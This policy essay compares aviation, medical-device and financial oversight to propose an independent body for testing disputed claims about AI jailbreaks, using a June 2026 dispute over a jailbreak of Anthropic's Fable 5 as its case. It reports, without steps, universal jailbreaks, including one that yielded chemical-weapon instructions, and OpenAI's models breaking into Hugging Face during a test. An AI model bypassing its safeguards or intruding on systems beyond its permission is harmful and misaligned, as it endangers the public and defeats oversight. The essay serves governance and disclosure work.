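The NTSB's independence let it identify problems with aircraft testing and oversight early, but it has no power to make the FAA follow its recommendations, and the problems weren't fixed. In 2014, after battery fires on Boeing's 787, it criticised inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and weak FAA oversight of Boeing. Boeing and the FAA were certifying the MAX at the time, and investigators later found similar problems there. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that in September 2019 the NTSB called for better flight testing of systems like those on the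 MAX.

The international panel was formally less independent, since it reported to the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, whose agency had let the MAX keep flying. It still criticised the FAA sharply. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, was a former chairman of the NTSB, and none of its FAA members had worked on certifying the MAX. But the FAA set the panel's terms, which did not include advising on whether the aircraft should return to service.

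### Reviewing an emergency order in five days

The NTSB also hears appeals when the FAA suspends or revokes a certificate, such as a pilot's licence. In an emergency, the FAA can make its order take effect at once. Until April 2000, nobody could ask for an administrative review of the FAA's finding that there was an emergency, according to vLex's *Practice and procedures*. Congress changed this after the case of Bob Hoover, a well-known aerobatic pilot whom the FAA had grounded for medical reasons even though several doctors had found him fit to fly.

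The timetable comes from the statute (49 U.S.C. 44709) and the NTSB's rules, which the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* summarises:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Petition against the finding of an emergency | 2 days after receiving the order |
| Ruling on that petition | 5 days after filing |
| Appeal against the order itself | 10 days after the FAA serves it |
| Hearing on the appeal | Complete within 30 days |
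| Final decision on the appeal | Within 60 days |

The order stays in force while the judge considers the petition. If the judge grants it, the certificate holder can go back to work until the appeal is decided. The judge rules from written filings, without a hearing, and nobody can appeal that ruling to the full Board. At the later hearing, both sides can present evidence and question witnesses, and the Board's final order can be appealed to a federal court.

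AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, an article critical of the procedure, reports that none of the 24 petitions filed by October 2000 succeeded. Six failed on procedural grounds and a judge denied the other 18. The FAA may have used its emergency powers mainly in strong cases, but the rules also made success very unlikely. The judge had to accept the FAA's factual allegations as true and decide only whether they justified calling the situation an emergency. When asked what could ever justify granting a petition, the chief judge replied that it "would be hard to think of any". The article's figures cover only the first six months, so they don't show how later petitions have fared.

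In one case, an aircraft dispatcher named Baird had trained at a college that kept incomplete records of her training. She sent the FAA more proof, heard nothing for about five months, and then received an emergency suspension. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the FAA's claim that she could not prove she was qualified.

On this timetable, Anthropic could have petitioned by 14 June and had a ruling by 19 June, 12 days before Fable 5 returned. A final decision might not have come until August. But if the judge had to accept the government's factual claims, he would have assumed that Amazon's technique gave users Mythos-level capabilities, which was the main point in dispute. A quick review of an AI restriction would therefore need someone who could test such claims. Five days would probably be enough to repeat Amazon's technique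 and compare the results with those of other models, but not to run a trial with human volunteers.

### The pace of design

The Boeing 737 MAX took almost five years to certify, even though it was a new version of an old design. In 2026 OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about seven months. If AI certification took as long as aircraft certification, most models would be obsolete before they were approved.

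Reviewing only what has changed would save time, but it would be riskier for AI than for aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach had missed how the MAX's changes worked together. Engineers can at least trace which parts of an aircraft a new component touches, whereas further training can change a model's behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training. The body would therefore have to repeat a broad set of tests on every major version.

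Repairs are also much faster for AI. Anthropic had a new classifier in place within three weeks of the directive, and could apply it to every user of Fable 5 at once because the model ran on servers it controlled. That speed makes a short restriction more practical than it was for the MAX. A central fix would not help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

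## What does medical device review show about comparing a product with those already on sale?

Aircraft regulators measure a new design against written safety rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often lets makers of medical devices meet an easier standard by showing that a new device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with a similar comparison when it reported that eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration. Such comparisons are quick, but they can be badly wrong if nobody ever tested the older product.

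### Three risk classes

Congress created the current system in 1976. It sorts devices by risk:

| Class | When a device belongs in it | Example | Usual review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General rules for all devices are enough to make it reasonably safe | Toothbrush | None |
| II | It also needs special controls, such as a performance standard | Infusion pump | 510(k) clearance |
| III | It supports life or could pose an unreasonable risk, and no known controls are enough | Pacemaker | Full premarket approval |

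For premarket approval, a manufacturer has to show directly that its device is safe and effective, normally with clinical data. Under the shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the manufacturer notifies the FDA at least 90 days before selling the device and shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review requested by the FDA, estimated that about a third of devices entering the market took this route, 67% were exempt from review, and only 1% went through premarket approval.

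### What counts as equivalent

Under a 1990 law, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology is significantly different, the manufacturer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

An AI tester could use that last condition. Suppose Fable 5 and a weaker model find the same known flaws in a sample of code. They are equivalent on that sample. But if the jailbreak might also give access to the ability to carry out autonomous attack chains, which sets Mythos apart, that would raise a different question, and the tester would have to examine that ability directly.

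The FDA's conditions have stopped very few devices. According to the Institute of Medicine, about 15% of the class II and III submissions that the FDA decided in fiscal years 2005 to 2007 involved new technology, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent. The 99.5% figure excludes submissions that manufacturers withdrew, so the true pass rate was probably lower.

The FDA and the Supreme Court have both said that clearance shows only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, which is less than many patients assume. The oldest predicates were on sale before 1976, and nobody has systematically assessed their safety. Similarly, a tester who finds that a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools has not shown that those tools are harmless.

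### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. Two months later Australia's joint replacement registry reported that surgeons were replacing it unusually often. By 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of the implants needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant worldwide that year.

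*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's predicates, the earlier devices on which its clearance rested, back more than five decades through 95 devices. Congress had intended class III devices, including metal-on-metal hips, to go through full approval. It let them use the shorter 510(k) route temporarily, and in 1990 told the FDA to set a timetable for ending this. At the end of 2012, 19 types of high-risk device could still use the shorter route.

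Long chains of predicates are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Most had only one or two direct predicates, but the typical mesh had 33 ancestors over about seven generations when the predicates' own predicates are included. Small differences can add up over such a chain. If each generation failed 5% more often than the last, a difference that would be easy to miss in a small study, the seventh would fail about 41% more often than the original (1.05⁷ ≈ 1.41). The moving baseline in jailbreak scoring carries the same risk.

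Manufacturers could also compare different parts of a device with different predicates. A developer might make a similar argument by showing that one older model can do the first step of an attack and another can do the second. That would be a fair point if an attacker could combine the two models, but a tester should try combining them before accepting the argument.

A device can serve as a predicate even after its manufacturer voluntarily recalls it, unless the FDA has removed it from the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a recalled predicate. The nearest equivalent in AI is a developer excusing a jailbreak by pointing to a rival whose safeguards are known to be broken.

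### The defence of the shorter route

The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the 510(k) route could not become a real test of safety as long as it relied on comparison with any earlier device. It recommended replacing the route once the FDA had enough information to design a better one. But it did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and thought long use of the older devices gave at least some confidence in them.

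The FDA kept the 510(k) route. In *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process*, it argues that stricter review than a device needs would delay patients' access and take staff away from riskier products. It also reports that fewer than 2% of 510(k) devices a year are subject to a recall in either of the two more serious categories. That figure is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The Institute of Medicine had already warned that recalls are a poor measure of safety, and a 2% annual risk would come to about 18% over ten years if each year's risk were independent.

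The FDA has tightened the system since the report. It has barred 1,758 devices from serving as predicates since 1976, 84% of them since 2012. The average submission has more than doubled in length since 2009, to over 1,000 pages. In 2019 the FDA also began letting manufacturers of some well-understood devices meet fixed performance criteria instead of comparing their devices directly with a predicate. This prevents drift, because the criteria stay the same when a slightly worse product reaches the market.

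The FDA was slow to tighten its rules for metal-on-metal hips. It proposed requiring full approval in January 2013, more than two years after the worldwide recall, and issued the final order in February 2016. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant Systems* records that the agency has approved no metal-on-metal total hip replacement since then, so nobody can legally market one in the United States. The agency has approved two metal-on-metal resurfacing systems, which cap the head of the thighbone instead of replacing it.

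I think comparison with products already on sale is a better argument for allowing a jailbroken model than it was for allowing the hip implant. Withdrawing a bad implant helps patients even if other bad ones remain on sale, because patients want the safest implant and their surgeons can choose a good one. But attackers want the most capable model they can get, so withdrawing one does little while an equally useful one remains available.

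### When the FDA and a manufacturer disagree

A manufacturer that disagrees with the FDA usually starts by appealing to the supervisor of the official who made the decision. For important decisions, such as a refusal to clear a device, it has 30 days to appeal. The FDA's *Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH) Appeals Processes* (2022) explains that if the manufacturer asks for a meeting, the supervisor must hold it within 30 days and decide within another 30. Without a meeting, the supervisor must decide within 45 days of the appeal. The supervisor normally considers only evidence already on file.

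The FDA also has panels of outside experts who advise it on difficult applications. A supervisor can send an appeal to one of these panels, or ask individual experts for written opinions, but the FDA does this only in unusual cases because of the cost. No statutory deadline applies once outside experts are involved.

The FDA's Medical Devices Dispute Resolution Panel considers scientific disputes that remain unresolved after these stages. Its voting members are three permanent members with broad scientific experience and at least three specialists chosen for the case. Consumers and industry each have a non-voting representative. The FDA and the company argue against each other before the panel, and the chair reports its findings, including any minority views, within 15 days of the meeting. The director of the FDA's device centre then makes the final decision.

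Few companies have used it. Jeffrey Shapiro, a lawyer at the firm now called Hogan Lovells, estimated in 2003 that a case would take about four months if the FDA met all its targets. He warned that a case could take a company as much effort as an ordinary panel review of a new product, and that some companies feared retaliation from the officials they were criticising.

The panel's first case was Intergel, a gel meant to reduce internal scarring after gynaecological surgery. The Los Angeles Times' *Surgical Gel Sales Halted After Reports of 3 Deaths* reported that the FDA had refused to approve the gel because studies suggested that, compared with standard treatment, it nearly doubled the risk of infection and prevented only one scar per patient. In 2001 the panel voted 4–0 for the manufacturer, as BioWorld reported, and criticised the FDA staff's work on the case. The FDA approved the gel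 that November for open surgery only.

In March 2003 the manufacturer suspended sales worldwide. The Los Angeles Times reported that by then there had been about 103 complaints of pain, scarring and repeat operations, and reports of three deaths. The FDA said that the reports alone did not establish the cause. Gynecare (2003), the Johnson & Johnson division that sold the gel, told doctors that some of the problems had followed uses the FDA had not approved. The staff whom the panel overruled may have been right, but there is not enough evidence to be sure.

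In December 2006 the panel met for only the second time and agreed with the FDA's refusal to approve a heart device (MD+DI's *Rarely Used Panel Sides with FDA*). The following April it voted 5–0 against another company, whose trial of a heart catheter had persistent problems with data collection.

The panel was willing to rule either way, but the FDA chooses its members and can reject its advice. The equivalent in June 2026 would have been for the Commerce Department to pick experts to review its own directive and then decide whether to accept their advice. Intergel shows that even a unanimous independent panel can approve a product that later has problems, so an AI body should be able to reopen a case when new evidence appears.

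### Ordering a device off the market

The FDA can force a recall if it finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious harm or death. FDA's *21 CFR Part 810*, the regulation that sets out the procedure, defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. The FDA must first give the company a chance to consult with the agency. It can then order the company to stop distribution at once and tell health professionals to stop using the device. The order must state the grounds for the finding.

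| Next step | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| Company requests a hearing | Set in the order, normally at least 3 working days after receiving it |
| Hearing | No later than 10 working days after the order |
| Decision to confirm, change or cancel the order, or to require a recall | Within 15 working days of the hearing |

A company can ask for a written review instead of a hearing, and the official who issued the order must answer within 15 working days. The procedure is quick but not independent, because both the review and the hearing take place within the FDA. The FDA can also refuse a hearing if the company raises no genuine and substantial issue of fact.

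If the Commerce Department had followed the same timetable after its directive of 12 June, Anthropic would have had a hearing by 29 June and a decision by 21 July. The models came back sooner than that. A chance to consult beforehand and written grounds would have helped Anthropic more, since it complained that Lutnick's letter contained no specifics.

The regulation also bars the FDA from ordering a recall from hospitals if removing the device would be more dangerous than leaving it in use, unless the hospitals can replace it immediately. Officials deciding whether to withdraw an AI model could apply the same test to the security teams that rely on it.

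The FDA hardly ever uses its power to order recalls. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) counts four mandatory recalls since 1990, the last in 1992. Manufacturers voluntarily carried out all 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. They had found the problem themselves in 96% of cases, and the FDA had to make a formal request in only one.

The threat of a recall order may have some effect on companies, but FDA officials told GAO that issuing one takes a lot of time and staff, which gives them a reason to avoid it even when they are unhappy with a voluntary recall. They cannot make a company follow their advice on how to run a voluntary recall. In one case, the manufacturer wanted only to change a device's instructions, but agreed to remove the device after several conference calls with the FDA.

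The FDA has also been slow to end recalls. In the most serious category, it took an average of 263 working days to close a recall after the manufacturer had finished its part, partly because the agency lacked staff. Some industry groups told GAO that this delay could discourage patients from using a device that had already been fixed. An AI body would similarly need enough staff to retest a repaired model promptly, or a restriction could stay in place after the problem was fixed.

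### Reviewers chosen by the manufacturer

In the European Union, private organisations called "notified bodies" do most of the work that the FDA does before a device goes on sale. National authorities appoint and supervise them. A manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device chooses a notified body, pays it to check the device and the factory's quality controls, and can sell the device throughout the EU once it passes. This system draws on more expertise than most governments could employ, but a notified body that is too strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

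The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, had certified it since 1997. PIP had approval for implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but filled many with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the evidence. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

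PIP deceived TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, so the case doesn't prove that TÜV Rheinland went easy on a paying customer. The rules were weak. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. They had to act only when they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. Checking PIP's purchase records might have revealed that it was buying far too little of the approved silicone.

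Two months later the EU adopted a new regulation, 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. Notified bodies must now inspect a manufacturer at least once a year. They must also make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, when they test samples or check the production process. The lead auditor should not normally stay with the same manufacturer for more than three years. National authorities and experts from other EU countries jointly assess the notified bodies, and independent expert panels look at the clinical evidence for some of the riskiest devices. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or a notified body refused.

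Manufacturers still choose and pay their reviewers. The stricter rules also caused a shortage of reviewers, because notified bodies had to qualify again and existing devices needed new certificates. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, so that hospitals would not lose products they needed.

The White House accord has the same basic weakness, because each AI company hires its own auditor. Surprise checks would be easier for AI than for implants. An auditor could send test requests through ordinary customer accounts at any time and compare the results with those from the model the developer supplied for the audit. A difference might have an innocent cause, such as an update, but the developer would have to explain it.

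### Fees and deadlines

American manufacturers also pay for their reviews, but they cannot choose another regulator. Congress introduced device user fees in 2002 because the FDA lacked the resources to review applications, and has renewed them every five years since. A manufacturer pays when it applies, whatever the result. In the 2025 fiscal year the standard fee was about $540,000 for full approval and $24,000 for a 510(k) submission.

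In return, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry. For example, it aims to decide 95% of 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer to answer questions. No single payment depends on a favourable decision, but the goals still put pressure on the FDA because it has to return to industry and Congress for the next agreement.

The best evidence that such deadlines affect decisions comes from medicines, which the FDA has reviewed under a similar arrangement since 1992. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that drug approvals clustered just before the deadlines. Drugs approved then later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings, than those approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data behind an earlier version of this finding. Harder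 cases may also be more likely to run up to the deadline, which would explain some of the difference even if reviewers did not rush.

This evidence concerns the deadlines more than the money, and it does not show that companies bought approvals. An AI body could easily separate its funding from its deadlines. It could collect a fixed levy from all large developers, so that its income did not depend on any one case, and still work to a deadline. If the evidence was inadequate by then, it could report the claim as unresolved, which would relieve some of the pressure to reach a verdict too soon.

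## How could the body be set up, and how would it handle a case?

A fixed levy on large developers could pay for the body. Its founders would still have to decide who may bring a claim, who appoints the staff and what they may see, whether anyone can refuse to cooperate, how soon the staff must report, and whether their findings are binding. In 2026 a Washington think tank, a US senator, the head of Google DeepMind and a large group of researchers each proposed a different arrangement, disagreeing mostly about who should employ the testers.

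### The main design choices

Governments and developers should be able to bring claims, since they were the two sides in June. Outside researchers should be able to as well, because they find many of the flaws. Claimants will often have interests of their own. Amazon, for example, has invested in Anthropic but also develops competing models. The body could require claimants to declare such interests and still accept their claims, because it will test the evidence anyway.

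The body would also need a way to limit the number of cases. FAR.AI's toolkit alone produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. If researchers reported each one separately, handling them would take up all of the body's time. It could treat variants of one technique as a single case and reserve its fastest procedure for claims that might lead a government to restrict a model.

Whoever can dismiss the director can influence the findings, so the director needs a long fixed term and protection from dismissal except for misconduct. A government could also apply pressure by withdrawing the security clearances that some staff would need to see its evidence, shutting those staff out of a case.

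Testers may need only an ordinary customer account to repeat a jailbreak. They need a version of the model with the classifiers switched off to compare it with and without its safeguards, and the developer's logs to look for past misuse. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These promises go further than earlier practice, but a company could withdraw its promise during a dispute.

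That is one argument for making cooperation compulsory. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defends voluntary testing, noting that developers have submitted facial recognition systems to NIST for years and that customers use the rankings to choose between them. This works when a good result helps sell the product, but a developer facing a recall has much less reason to volunteer. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow, and asked for mandatory, independent audits. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should have to test the most advanced models before release, though Microsoft develops models itself.

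The duty to cooperate should also cover the government and the claimant. If officials offered only the kind of "verbal evidence" that Anthropic complained about in June, the body could report that the claim was untested.

There is also disagreement about whether the body should have the power to stop a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor with that power because outside evaluators today can only inspect models and warn about them. But deciding to withdraw a model means weighing the danger against the loss to defenders, and skill in testing doesn't qualify anyone to do that. Companies and officials would also lobby much harder to influence a body that could shut down a product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a model. The body could supply the measurements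 for such a procedure and leave the decision to someone else.

### Reports from outside researchers

Researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere suitable to report it. Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, wrote in August that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report one. Both companies pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from researchers they have accepted, who must sign a confidentiality agreement and cannot see the grading criteria. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting vulnerabilities.

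In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for making a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

When a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who has signed one company's confidentiality agreement may not be free to warn the others.

Developers also decide how severe each report is, and they have reasons to rate it low. A serious jailbreak embarrasses a company that has advertised its safeguards, and a written record of a known danger could later help someone suing it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence, though they offer no direct evidence. An understaffed safety team might behave the same way. Researchers have the opposite incentive, since a higher rating brings more credit and often more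 money. Neither side's rating is therefore a good basis for a government decision.

Public pressure seems to help. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can also send it to other affected developers.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would:

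- accept reports all year round from people whose identity it had checked
- grade every report by a common published standard
- tell all affected developers and the relevant government agencies at the same time, and give them a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher publishes
- pay rewards from a fund that developers contribute to, and publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took

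Their precedent is the CERT Coordination Center, which has taken reports of software flaws and arranged fixes between companies since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the same centre. It still depends on developers choosing to take part.

The technical body could run the clearinghouse itself. This would keep its staff in practice between major disputes and give it the routine work that the OPCW's challenge inspections lack. The main drawback is that a collection of working jailbreaks would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so the body should delete the details needed to reproduce each one once developers have fixed it.

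A clearinghouse might have changed the June dispute considerably. The public does not know whether Amazon and the other companies that called officials had found one technique or several. A clearinghouse that received all their reports could have compared them that evening.

### Testing by the US government

CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to set up a standing process for jailbreak reports. Staff would reproduce each reported jailbreak and variations on it, try them on other companies' models, rate their severity, inform the rest of the government and decide what is safe to publish. The two agencies would also meet with developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

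This could start sooner than any other arrangement because both agencies already exist. They also have access to secret intelligence, which a private tester might not. But the government would be judging its own claim. In June, CAISI answered to the Secretary who signed the directive, and the NSA reportedly already wanted export controls.

CNAS correctly answers that the process would only inform the government's decision, but biased information is still a problem. Jake Taylor, who helped establish the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, offers a better reply. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) proposes that CAISI publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, so that outsiders can check its work. Some worry that this would help adversaries, but he points out that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public too. The comparison only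 partly works, because test questions lose their value once published, while a good encryption method stays secure. CAISI could avoid this problem by publishing only its methods.

An independent agency created by statute would be harder to pressure. Congress has considered several bills that move toward this, but they would leave the testers in the Commerce Department. Office of Sen. Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes an AI Safety Review Office under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary of Commerce, which would have written a "take-home test" for developers to run on their own models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that a June 2026 draft bill would write CAISI into law. Brookings also wanted Congress to make the institute permanent while keeping it inside NIST.

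A statute like these would not have protected the institute's staff from Secretary Lutnick, but it would prevent a new administration from simply closing the institute and might stop it from changing so often. The institute began as the AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* called its American partner the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is apparently CAISI under its third name in three years.

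Congress would therefore have to put the agency outside Commerce, with its own budget. Even then, the president might be able to dismiss its head, because the Supreme Court has since 2020 widened the president's power to remove the heads of independent agencies. Congress could prevent this by placing the body in the legislative branch, as it did with GAO, whose head serves a single 15-year term and can be removed only by Congress. A legislative agency cannot enforce the law, so this arrangement would suit a body that reports findings but not one that orders shutdowns.

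Setting up the agency could also be slow, because Congress might take years to pass the law and the agency would then have to compete with AI companies for staff. Developers may oppose it less than expected, since OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports stronger public institutions for testing models before release. Microsoft adds that governments can build on methods that companies and outside testers already use.

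### Testing paid for by developers

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that regulates American securities brokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

The AI version would test frontier models before release for dangerous capabilities and cyber risks, and check whether anyone can bypass their safeguards. PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says the body would cover open and closed models from any country. Hassabis hopes it could become the basis for international standards.

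By Taylor's account, the leading developers would fund the body and volunteer their models up to thirty days before release. He objects that this "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Taylor now runs an AI company, Axiomatic AI, and would rather expand the role of the federal centre he helped to create, but his objection is serious.

Supporters of the plan could reply that FINRA's brokers don't control it, because the Commission has to approve its rules. American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. If the AI body had a government supervisor and compulsory membership, developers could not simply leave after a bad result. If testing were only voluntary, the body would lack much of what gives FINRA its authority.

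The body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which oversees thousands of firms and hardly loses any income when one leaves. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would put only about five companies in its top tier. If five companies paid equally for a tester, losing one would cut its budget by a fifth.

Private auditors are another option. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want for-profit and non-profit auditors to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, including training processes, company records and interviews with staff. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

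| Level | What it means | When |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at how it manages risk | Recommended soon for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and a check on the full range of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
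| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

In June, a tester would have had to trust that the system Anthropic supplied was the one Amazon's researchers had used. An auditor could have reduced the uncertainty by comparing the supplied system's answers with saved answers from the public version, but no auditor can yet eliminate it.

To stop auditors from going easy on their clients, Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor, and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and industry. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Its model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. They also want new ways of paying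 auditors. One possibility is for the technical body to choose the auditor in each case and pay it from the levy.

Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain business from the plan. Congress is considering a version of the plan. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes annual independent audits for large developers. The few very large ones would also have to retain a licensed private verifier to assess them continuously. Such a verifier would already know the safeguards when a dispute began, but it would need enough protection from its client to report bad news.

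### Examiners inside the companies

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, unveiled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* on 17 November, according to Targeted News Service. He proposes stationing federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear power plants. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while the companies were still building them. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

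Taylor wants testers inside the companies for similar reasons. He compares AI testing to chipmaking, where a test at the end of the production line shows only that a chip has failed, while measurements at each step show where it went wrong. In July, Hugging Face stopped the break-in by OpenAI's models five days before OpenAI realised that one of its tests was responsible. An examiner at OpenAI with access to the test logs might have made the connection sooner.

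In June, an examiner based at Anthropic could have read Amazon's report, watched the demonstration and preserved the model within hours. But examiners who spend years with the same colleagues might become reluctant to criticise them. They would also know one company's models well but have little experience with its competitors' models, and they would need that experience to judge capability gain.

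Americans for Responsible Innovation addresses both problems in a scenario about an imaginary developer. Examiners based at the company work with a separate team from a national laboratory, which arrives 45 days before the company starts using a new model internally. The team's members specialise in one kind of risk and test for it at every developer, so they can compare models. The laboratory also has special authority over hiring and pay, which would help it compete for staff. Rotating the resident examiners between companies would further reduce the risk that they become too loyal to one.

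Neither arrangement makes the examiners independent of the government. Kelly's framework calls them independent but doesn't name the agency that would employ them. If that agency were the Commerce Department, the examiners would have faced the same conflict in June as CAISI's staff.

### A foreign or multinational tester

The US government could also agree in advance to let a foreign institute examine disputed claims. UK AISI is the obvious candidate because it has three years of experience and had already tested Fable 5's safeguards. A body with staff and money from several countries would be harder for any one government to control but would take much longer to negotiate.

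A foreign tester depends on the consent of the government it might contradict. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that nobody outside the process knows whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain could not compel access either, which the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists as a gap in British law.

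A treaty or standing licence could guarantee access before a dispute began. The US government would probably still refuse to share its most sensitive intelligence, but most questions about Amazon's finding did not depend on intelligence. A foreign laboratory could repeat the technique and compare models while American staff with security clearances examined any secret evidence.

### How the models compare

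The ratings below are judgements, and assume that each organisation works roughly as its supporters intend.

| Model | Independence | Speed | Expertise | Access to secrets | Resistance to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and NSA | Low when the government makes the claim | High, since both exist | High | High for intelligence, voluntary for company data | Low |
| Statutory agency | High if outside Commerce | Slow to create, then fast | Depends on pay | High if the law requires it | High |
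| FINRA-style body | High from government, lower from developers | Fairly fast | High | Good for company data, limited for intelligence | Medium, with few members paying |
| Accredited auditors | Medium, lower if the developer pays | Fast if already under contract | High but scarce | Good for company data, limited for intelligence | Medium |
| Resident examiners | Depends on who employs them | Very high | High on one company | High | Medium, with rotation |
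| Foreign tester | High from the US government | Fast only with access agreed in advance | High at UK AISI | Limited | High, unless Washington withdraws access |

A combination would probably work better than any one of these. A small statutory agency outside Commerce could receive claims, set the rules for each test and publish the findings. It could pay accredited laboratories, including a foreign one, to run the tests, and rely on resident examiners to preserve the evidence. That would give it expertise without a large permanent staff, though each extra organisation would add delay and the risk of a leak. CNAS's process needs no new agency, so the government could start with that and move it out of Commerce later.

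### Working through the June case

This hypothetical timetable assumes that the body already had staff on call, access agreements and a set of private tasks, and that Amazon contacted it on Thursday 11 June, the day Andy Jassy spoke to the White House.

| Date | Step | What could delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Within six hours, Amazon submits its prompts, outputs, code samples and record of attempts. Anthropic preserves the system. | Lawyers want to review the material, or nobody recorded the failed attempts. |
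| Friday 12 June | A team that has not seen Amazon's outputs repeats the technique. | The instructions leave out a manual step, or need a skill that the team lacks. |
| Saturday 13 to Monday 15 June | Testers run the same tasks on Fable 5, with and without the jailbreak, and on the best alternatives. | Tasks run slowly, too few testers are available, or another developer blocks its model from the test. |
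| Tuesday 16 June | Reviewers give a provisional severity score and explain how uncertain it is. | Reviewers disagree about breadth or discoverability. |
| Wednesday 17 and Thursday 18 June | Anthropic, Amazon and the government reply to the draft. | One side produces new evidence, or evidence that the other is not allowed to see. |
| Friday 19 June | The body publishes a summary. | Officials need to check it for secrets, or the technique still works. |

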